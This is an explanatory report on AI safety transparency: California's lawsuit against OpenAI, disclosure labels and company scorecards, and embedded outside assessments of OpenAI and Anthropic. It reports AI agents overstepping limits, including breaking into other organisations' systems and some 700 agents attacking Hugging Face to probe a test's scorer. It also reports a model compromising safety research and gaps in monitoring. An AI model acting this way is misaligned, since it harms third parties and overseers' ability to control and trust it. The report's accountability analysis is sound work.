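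According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the number to an investigator, so it is fairly credible as a minimum. But it is hard to interpret without the severity of each case and the number of test runs, because "lost control" could describe anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

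California's attorney general had opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. His office says it still doesn't know the full scale of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If that is right, even an authority with the power to demand evidence can wait months for it. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

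The suit makes two claims:

- *Unfair competition*: California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The state says that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safety and let its agents into other organisations' systems without permission.
- *Public nuisance*: this covers conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

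News reports of the complaint do not mention SB 53 as a ground for either claim. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim under that law. But it may have little need to, because showing that OpenAI misled consumers doesn't require proving a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as a claim under SB 53 probably would.

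California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. IBTimes UK gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the complaint names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000. It might instead count each misleading statement, for example, and reach a far larger total. Still, a court order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

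OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said it had cooperated with the attorney general and would continue to. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models broke into systems they shouldn't have, which gives his first point some support, but other companies' failures wouldn't make a misleading statement by OpenAI true. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

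A complaint is also one-sided. Bonta is an elected official who wants to win, and he has no duty to present OpenAI's best evidence. The court process may be more informative than the complaint, since each side can demand the other's records and question witnesses under oath.

### "Trust but verify"

The thinking behind SB 53 comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047. The report recommends that the state "trust but verify". Because companies know their own models best, the state should let them design their own safety practices, but it should also make them disclose their evidence and give others the means to check it. The report cites tobacco companies as a cautionary example because they knew a great deal about the dangers of smoking that they didn't tell the public.

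*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this approach a year after SB 53 passed. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A law that produces evidence should help them choose better rules later. Detailed requirements written in 2024 would probably have done little to address swarms of agents that attack other companies during tests. A general duty to report can cover dangers that nobody predicted, provided its definitions are broad enough.

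The main objection to SB 53 is that it includes little verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and would leave enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. On this view, a self-report filed with officials is no better verified than one posted on the company's website.

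The Carnegie study says the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. That is a fair description of the general idea, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to inspect a company, demand its test records or run a test. Ziosi and colleagues partly concede this when they write that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. Some lawmakers have gone further, and Illinois's SB 315 deals with independent audits.

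A filing has some value even if nobody checks it at the time. Suppose a company tells Cal OES in March that it monitors all its internal agents, and an attack in July reveals that it doesn't. The attorney general can then compare the company's dated statement with the facts, and the company can't deny having made it. Companies that know this have a reason to check their own monitoring before they file. Filings from several companies would also let officials notice that one reports far fewer problems than the rest, and ask why.

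But this works only if the truth eventually comes out and the penalty is large enough to matter. Suppose an honest report would delay a release and cost the company €300 million. If the company had a turnover of €20 billion, the EU could fine it up to €600 million. Even at that maximum, lying would be profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught were above 50 per cent, so a heavy fine still depends on someone checking the filings. In California, where the maximum is $1 million per violation, the fine for a single false statement would be trivial even if the state were certain to discover it. Companies do have other reasons to be honest, including their reputations and the threat of suits like Bonta's.

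Few people are qualified to do that checking. Of the Carnegie study's writers and advisers, Michael Chen has since moved to Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI. Chen's move suggests that California has begun to hire people who can understand what companies send it. Officials will have to recruit many more of them, competing with AI companies that usually pay much higher salaries.

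## What consumers and the public can use

A person choosing between two chatbots can't demand the records behind a system card, as a director or the European Commission can, and probably wants an answer in a few seconds. Lawmakers have spent decades trying to give consumers quick answers about food, loans and cars, so there is a good deal of experience with both successful labels and ones that nobody read.

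### The argument over labels

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examine laws that make companies publish particular facts in order to change particular choices. They call this "targeted transparency". In their account, buyers must first get the information while they are choosing, in a form they can act on, and some of them must choose differently. Sellers must then notice and improve what they sell. If either side fails to react, the law achieves little. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 failed at the first step because people did not know what to do when the level rose from yellow to orange.

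Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), think this kind of failure is normal. Lawmakers like mandatory disclosure because it looks cheap and few people object to it, but it works only if lawmakers, companies and consumers each do a difficult job well. Consumers have the hardest job. One document may be too long to absorb, and even short documents add up when every seller has to provide one. At three minutes a page, a careful reader would need almost twelve hours for Anthropic's 232-page card for Opus 4.7, and would then have its rivals' cards to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that most people facing an unfamiliar decision want advice rather than data.

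Neither book gives much reason to hope that consumers will use system cards. The books differ on whether something far simpler would work better. For years, the best evidence that it could came from restaurants in Los Angeles.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, after a television exposé of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade to display in the window. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Diners could read the grade from the pavement, understand it without training and go elsewhere if they didn't like it.

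Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that customers responded to restaurants' hygiene grade cards and that restaurants improved. Restaurants with an A took in about 5.7 per cent more revenue than before the cards, while those with a C took in about 1 per cent less. Inspection scores rose, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

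*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, re-examined the illness figures using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They concluded that the data do not support the 20 per cent figure. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the county introduced its grades.

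Suppose that hospitals in Los Angeles and in a comparison region each normally admit 100 people a month with food poisoning. An outbreak raises the Los Angeles figure to 125. The county then introduces grades, the outbreak ends by itself, and admissions return to 100. Admissions in the comparison region stay at 100. Anyone comparing the two regions would conclude that grades had cut illness by 20 per cent, although the grades had no effect.

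To test this explanation, Ho and his co-authors looked for the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, none of which had changed how they graded restaurants. They found it there too.

Their re-analysis is about illness, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that diners paid attention to the grades. Inspection scores may have risen because kitchens got cleaner, or because inspectors added a point or two to spare restaurants a B. The fall in illness was the main reason to believe the kitchens were cleaner. There is therefore decent evidence that people will use a simple grade, but much weaker evidence that this one made anybody safer.

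Besides being simple, the grades had the advantage of coming from a county inspector who had visited the kitchen. If Los Angeles restaurants had graded themselves, nearly all of them would probably have posted an A.

### A facts label for AI models

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually known as a16z, has proposed a short label for AI. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, suggests that the law require a fact sheet from the developer of each new base model, but not from companies that adapt someone else's model. It could include:

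- the date on which the model's training data ends;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the location of the developer's headquarters;
- links to the terms of service and, where relevant, the privacy policy;
- possibly, scores on well-established standard tests.

The firm has an interest in keeping the list short, because it invests in AI start-ups, which would have to pay for longer disclosures, and also holds a stake in OpenAI. Perault is open about the firm's interest in start-ups. He argues that a large company can hand a disclosure rule to its lawyers, while a start-up may not even have a general counsel. That is a fair point, but lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California largely did in SB 53.

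Perault also expects a requirement to predict an AI model's future dangers to fail under the First Amendment, which limits the US government's power to make companies speak. Courts are readiest to accept required commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A federal appeals court has ruled against parts of two California laws on these grounds. One made companies assess the risk that children would encounter harmful material online, and the other made social media companies report on how they moderate content.

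This constitutional argument is stronger against forecasts than against test results. "The model refused 88 of 100 dangerous requests" and the name of any outside group that tested the model are both as factual as a release date. A label could include both without requiring a company to give its opinion about the future, so the argument doesn't fully explain why a16z's list leaves them out.

The list would be somewhat useful as a consumer label. A user who knows that a model's training data ends in April won't rely on its training for the result of a match in June. But nothing on the list would help her decide whether to believe what the model tells her about a rash.

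### What users and business customers want to know

Surveys suggest that users most want this last kind of help. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 policymakers. The study also included a group discussion with some of the users.

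They asked the users to imagine putting a health question to an AI system and to choose the three features that would help them most. The users most often chose sources (74 per cent), followed by a plain explanation of how the system reached its answer (66 per cent). For the health question, 44 per cent chose a statement of what people should and shouldn't use the system for, compared with 12 per cent of the same users for a low-stakes question. Six per cent chose a "nutrition label" and 4 per cent chose an independent audit.

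These choices make sense because a label that describes a model in general can't tell a user whether a particular answer is right, even if the model gets 95 per cent of health questions right. Users also strongly wanted the system to show a confidence level for each answer, and few thought their current tool did so. But confidence levels have a credibility problem too, because an individual user has no way to check that about nine in ten of the answers marked "90 per cent sure" are right.

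Only 29 per cent of these users had used or heard of system cards, compared with 73 per cent of builders and 68 per cent of policymakers. When Smith and colleagues asked respondents how well current practice met their needs, 28 per cent of users answered "very well", compared with 53 per cent of builders and 49 per cent of policymakers.

The study is better evidence of what people notice than of what would protect them. Participants chose from a list in an imaginary situation, and most had probably never seen a nutrition label for AI, so the 6 per cent is weak evidence against a good one. Few diners in 1997 would have asked for a letter grade in a restaurant window. The low figure for audits isn't an argument against them either. Airline passengers don't ask to see the maintenance log, but they are safer because somebody checks it. The sample also isn't representative, because the researchers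 recruited most of the users and builders through an online research platform and most of the policymakers through their own contacts.

Business customers need more information than a facts label or a list of sources provides. When Smith and colleagues asked the builders to choose between models for a product, 77 per cent wanted at least one item about the developer's practices, such as its training data, its test results or what a customer can do when something goes wrong. Only 56 per cent wanted such an item when the task was asking a chatbot an ordinary question.

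A hospital that wants a model to draft letters to patients needs to know whether the developer keeps the patients' data, how well the model resists malicious instructions hidden in a document, and how much notice it will get before the model changes. If the letters contain mistakes, the patients will blame the hospital. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores how much 13 AI companies disclose, suggests that customers who take on a model's risks in this way push developers to be more open. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points out of 100, while the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged about 22. These are very small groups, and Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. Still, a hospital has more leverage than a person with a monthly subscription because it can refuse to sign a contract until it gets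 an answer.

### Risks that fall on other people

A consumer label is a poor defence against a catastrophe caused by AI, because the harm would fall almost entirely on people other than the customer who chose the model. By contrast, a diner who ignores a C hygiene grade in a restaurant window is risking her own health.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, which would justify a lot of caution. But the world has about eight billion people, so any one customer's chance of dying in the disaster is about 1 in 80 million a year. Switching to a rival wouldn't spare her that risk, because everyone else could still buy the model. She could reasonably ignore the label and choose the chatbot that writes better.

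A label of this kind could also help people who want to misuse a model. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen, for example, could use it to find the model with the worst grade for biological misuse.

Some people think of others' welfare when they shop, as buyers of dolphin-safe tuna do, and a government department could refuse to buy from any developer below a certain grade. Engineers may also consider grades when choosing an employer, and AI companies compete hard to hire them. But most people who worry about a catastrophe can do more about it as voters than as customers. To vote on it, they need to know how companies compare and whether the law is strong enough, and a subscription page isn't the place for that information.

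### Scoring the companies

The public gets most of its information about AI safety second-hand, from journalists, researchers and raters. Ratings are the closest thing to a restaurant hygiene grade, because they reduce thousands of pages to a number that fits in a headline.

The transparency index uses 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 are about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about how people get and use it. A company earns one point for each question it answers adequately in public. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers separately, agreed on 89 per cent and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could object or publish more, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

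The average score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues present this as a decline in transparency, but much of the drop comes from a change in which companies they scored. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only about 6 points on average. The other 11 points came about because five companies that had averaged about 63 were no longer in the index, and four new ones, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22.

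The questions changed too, as only nine stayed exactly the same and many became stricter. A company could once get a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. In 2024, all 14 companies wrote their own reports for the index. In 2025, only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material. Those six scored about half as high as the companies' own reports, partly because companies can disclose information that outsiders couldn't have found.

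Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than before, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. OpenAI no longer named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Anthropic and Google lost 5 and 6 points, which the stricter questions could easily explain. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history.

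The framework ratings by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, cover only what companies promise. Each framework gets a score from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria, and a firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, the median was 18 per cent, and Cohere came last with 8 per cent. These scores are low, but they are measured against the high standard set by aviation and nuclear power. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Anthropic's score is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026.

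The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the broadest of the three scorecards. The July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index used 33 indicators in six domains, including current harms and plans for preventing a catastrophe. A panel of outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades. The best overall grade was a C+ in both the July and December 2025 editions.

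| | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | SaferAI's framework ratings | AI Safety Index, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | C |
| Google | 41 | 20% | C− |
| Meta | 31 | 21% | D |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | D |

### What the scores leave out

A high transparency score doesn't mean that a model is safe. In the transparency index, a company gets one point for disclosing how much water it used in training and one for testing its model's risks before release and publishing the results. Only four of the 13 companies earned the second point. IBM deserves credit for answering almost everything, but its Granite model cost about $10 million to build and is far from the frontier, so it had fewer secrets to protect and less danger to report. A company could also publish alarming test results, earn the point and release the model anyway.

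SaferAI's ratings have a similar limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A framework can score well for having capability thresholds even if the thresholds are far too high. Companies may also break their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed the company to sharing test results.

Raters disagree, too. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21 per cent to 20, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit promises, whereas other raters also count things like safety research and model cards. SaferAI's order also depends on how it weights its criteria. It gives four groups of criteria equal weight, but if it had counted the group on reducing risks twice, Google DeepMind would have led by 22 per cent to 21.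 Readers can ignore a gap of a point or two. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that finished third, which it discloses only in a footnote.

Companies respond to raters, and this would be the hardest part of the cycle to reproduce with consumer labels for AI. For the 2024 transparency index, companies published new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. In response to the 2025 edition, several said for the first time how they protect their models from theft. But the pressure isn't very strong. Half as many companies wrote their own reports in 2025 as in 2024, and one that declined said its team was too busy. Companies also learn what earns marks. Wan and colleagues gave them sample answers in 2025, and nearly all of IBM's answers followed the samples' format. That makes the answers easier to compare, but part of a company's score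 then reflects how hard it worked on the form.

### Reading the cards for everyone else

A scorecard records whether a company published a test result, but it usually takes an expert to notice that the result contradicts the summary on page one. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the Norwegian research institute Simula, points to a finding by the UK's AISI in Anthropic's own card. Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions and at handling conversations about self-harm. The analysis criticizes Anthropic for reporting these setbacks quietly, beneath a reassuring headline.

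Few journalists would have found that on the day of the release, and a rater would probably have given Anthropic credit for publishing it. But "seven times" is hard to interpret by itself, so a good review would also give the two rates being compared. A rise from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent calls for a very different reaction from a rise from 10 to 70 per cent.

At the moment, cards get this kind of attention when someone like thezvi has spare time. Some people who work on AI safety want to organise it, perhaps through a small permanent group that reviews every major card. Its staff would check whether each conclusion follows from the evidence, look for other explanations, such as the model recognising the test, and send each section to the people who designed the tests in it. They would also keep a public list of improvements for the next card. Employees of the AI companies might benefit as much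 as anyone, since they too can believe a comforting conclusion that rests on weak evidence.

The group would have to finish its review before the next model made it out of date. It would also have to avoid punishing openness. A company that publishes hundreds of pages gives critics far more material than one that publishes ten, and if reviewers only criticise what they can read, companies will learn to publish less. One remedy is for reviewers who criticise Anthropic's handling of a problem to ask, in the same article, whether Google and OpenAI have looked for that problem in their own models.

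Reviewers and raters can work only with what a company has published. SaferAI ranked OpenAI's framework second out of twelve, but in June 2026 someone could have read that framework and every system card OpenAI had released without learning that the company wasn't running its monitoring software on its hacking tests. Only someone with access to OpenAI's internal records could have found that out.

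## How outside assessors with inside access work

Developers have let outsiders test their models before release for several years. OpenAI has done so since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of hacking, laboratory planning and deception, among other things. A group that has only the model can find out how it responds to a prompt, but not whether the company monitors its own tests or what the engineers who trained the model worry about. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few assessors work inside the company, which the industry calls embedding. These assessors can read internal records and question staff.

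### From scope to publication

An assessment starts with an agreement about what the assessor will examine. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the subject is "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. OpenAI and Apollo have turned this into four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim could turn out to be false, so readers will know what would count as a bad result. But the agreement also determines what the assessor won't examine. An assessor who agreed to study only the models that staff use for their work could do so thoroughly without ever seeing the records of a hacking test.

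The two sides then settle what the assessor can see. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce says it will get a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, many old transcripts, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Without such a list, readers couldn't tell whether an assessor had ignored a question or couldn't get the records to pursue it.

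Once it has access, the assessor can run its own tests, reread old transcripts or recalculate the company's figures from the raw data. It also interviews staff, because records often need explaining. Suppose a log shows that a monitor was off for a week in May. An engineer may know whether this was a fault, an experiment or a decision, and may also mention that the same thing happened in March on a system the assessor didn't know about.

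The company sees a draft of the report before anyone else, and can point out factual errors and ask the assessor to remove confidential information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want companies to have a structured chance to correct errors without influencing the conclusions. In practice, it is hard to tell a correction from an attempt to influence the conclusions. A company that objects to the word "serious" for a flaw may be correcting a mistake or asking for a kinder report.

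An assessment often produces two reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest that directors, executives and sometimes regulators get the full version, while the public gets a summary or a redacted copy. The company may also want time to fix a problem before anyone reads about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles OpenAI published in September. A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it needs an end date so that the company can't use it to bury the finding.

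### Four levels of assurance

Two assessors can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much an assessor took on trust.

| Level | What the assessor relies on | Feasibility and use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, usually about one system | The best practice in early 2026, and a suitable baseline for frontier AI |
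| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's own statements, and a view of the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Assessors need more access at higher levels. This access can include the model's internal workings, the training process, the division of computing power among projects, records of management decisions, and interviews.

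Suppose a company says that its monitor covered every internal agent in October. At AAL-1, an assessor might test the monitor but accept the company's list of agents. At AAL-2, she might read the logs and question the people who keep them, so she would probably find an honest mistake. At AAL-3, she might choose for herself which machines to inspect and compare the logs with records of computing use. To reach AAL-4, she would have to be sure that nobody had forged the logs or run the agents somewhere she didn't know about.

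Nobody can yet do that, so every assessment in 2026 assumed that the company wasn't running an elaborate fraud. This seems a fair assumption about a company with thousands of employees, because many of them would have to keep the secret. It is much more likely that a file is missing an unfavorable run, or that a manager describes a procedure that staff don't follow. An assessor at AAL-2 has a reasonable chance of catching either problem.

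Brundage and colleagues have a stake in the proposal because they include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would do much of the work if companies adopted it. But they openly acknowledge that half of their scale is out of reach, an admission that people trying to sell a service would not usually make.

They also think findings should expire, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An assessor would state the assumptions behind a finding and withdraw the finding once those assumptions no longer held. For example, an assessor who had approved a monitor would withdraw the approval if the company began using a model whose reasoning was less visible.

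### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports began as a review of documents. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument, made in the February 2026 Risk Report, that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence it saw included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

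METR published two reviews in May, one of the report as it first received it and one that covered the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended that readers use the original review. Publishing a review of the original text is useful because readers who get only an assessor's opinion of the final text see an outside expert agreeing with the company and don't learn what the company first wrote.

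METR had much deeper access when it reviewed the same section of the August 2026 report. Anthropic gave it a private version and a great deal of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that the public report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

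METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk but disputed part of the argument for it. Someone who read only the public report would have had little basis for either judgement. But METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered, and Anthropic had released stronger models by then.

METR has examined other companies besides Anthropic. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a month-long study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned agents that companies use internally. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers had less reassurance about two other investigations that summer.

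### Two investigations inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face but spent six, over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, which gave them a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from an incomplete record, perhaps without knowing it.

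OpenAI may have left things out because it hadn't found them, not because it was hiding them. It had an enormous number of transcripts to search, and its staff were still working out what had happened. An assessor who accepts a company's first batch of files without asking for more will leave out the same things.

Their report, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. To judge their motive, somebody had to read what the agents had written to one another.

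OpenAI removed non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that the report had otherwise lost nothing that mattered to what they concluded. Both groups defended their findings and spoke well of the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this worry had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report. Its tone may therefore be somewhat milder than they would have chosen by themselves.

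The same two groups ran a separate pilot inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, each sending one researcher. CNA reports that the researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site, and the laptops it lent them never left the building. The researchers found several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and security.

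OpenAI said it had since fixed all the problems that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, so the public again has only the company's word for them. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood had agreed to this in advance. They had also given OpenAI the right to remove sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose whether it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything, or how important it was. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

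Still, the pilot probably did some good. An assessment can make a company safer without giving the public much reason to believe that it is, and OpenAI could fix weaknesses its own staff had missed whether or not anyone outside the company read about them.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup was due to its use of AI in its own research. If AI speeds up the work of building better AI, each generation of models could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to test it.

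METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessors held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also gave them results for models it had not released.

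METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. It found that Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain about the underlying rate of improvement. It concluded that this was "around twice" the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

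Those ranges are wide, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Another is that rival companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

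Anthropic had already published lower figures than METR's. Its September system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure was higher because it included the newest unreleased models, a correction nobody could have made from public information. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the underlying pace has barely changed.

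METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now moves at twice its old speed, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the company would move at about 1.2 times its old speed. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people with the research, although they saw signs that it would soon do more by itself.

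The assessors questioned what employees believed. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging system, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. A company that wanted to impress or alarm readers might have quoted that figure. METR treated it as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

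METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow Anthropic down in the next twelve months, but said that its view had changed during the assessment and that it might have missed something. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. She wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety framework, it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

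METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. METR could also say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so the public version included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

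Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for them: details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the danger METR was worried about.

The second reason is valid but broad. If Anthropic has found a much better way to use AI in research, nobody who fears a race should want it to publish the method. But the same reason could justify withholding almost anything that explains why a company is succeeding, which is what a reader would need to check the finding. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. It added that its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to interpret the missing evidence, much of which had several plausible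 meanings.

The report gives outsiders an expert opinion and a rough idea of the evidence behind it, which is much better than Anthropic's opinion alone. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion, but that is only modest evidence that it would allow a finding that was bad news for everyone, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may have welcomed this conclusion.

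### The promises of September

Much of this work began before the companies made any general promise to allow it. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Reuters reports that he wanted them to be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that evaluators at his company would have "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

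At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who has called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation was one of its four measures. The accord is one page long and doesn't specify how to carry out an evaluation, so a company could keep its promise with either a six-month investigation or a short visit.

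More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, signed a letter that asked for outside assessors to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

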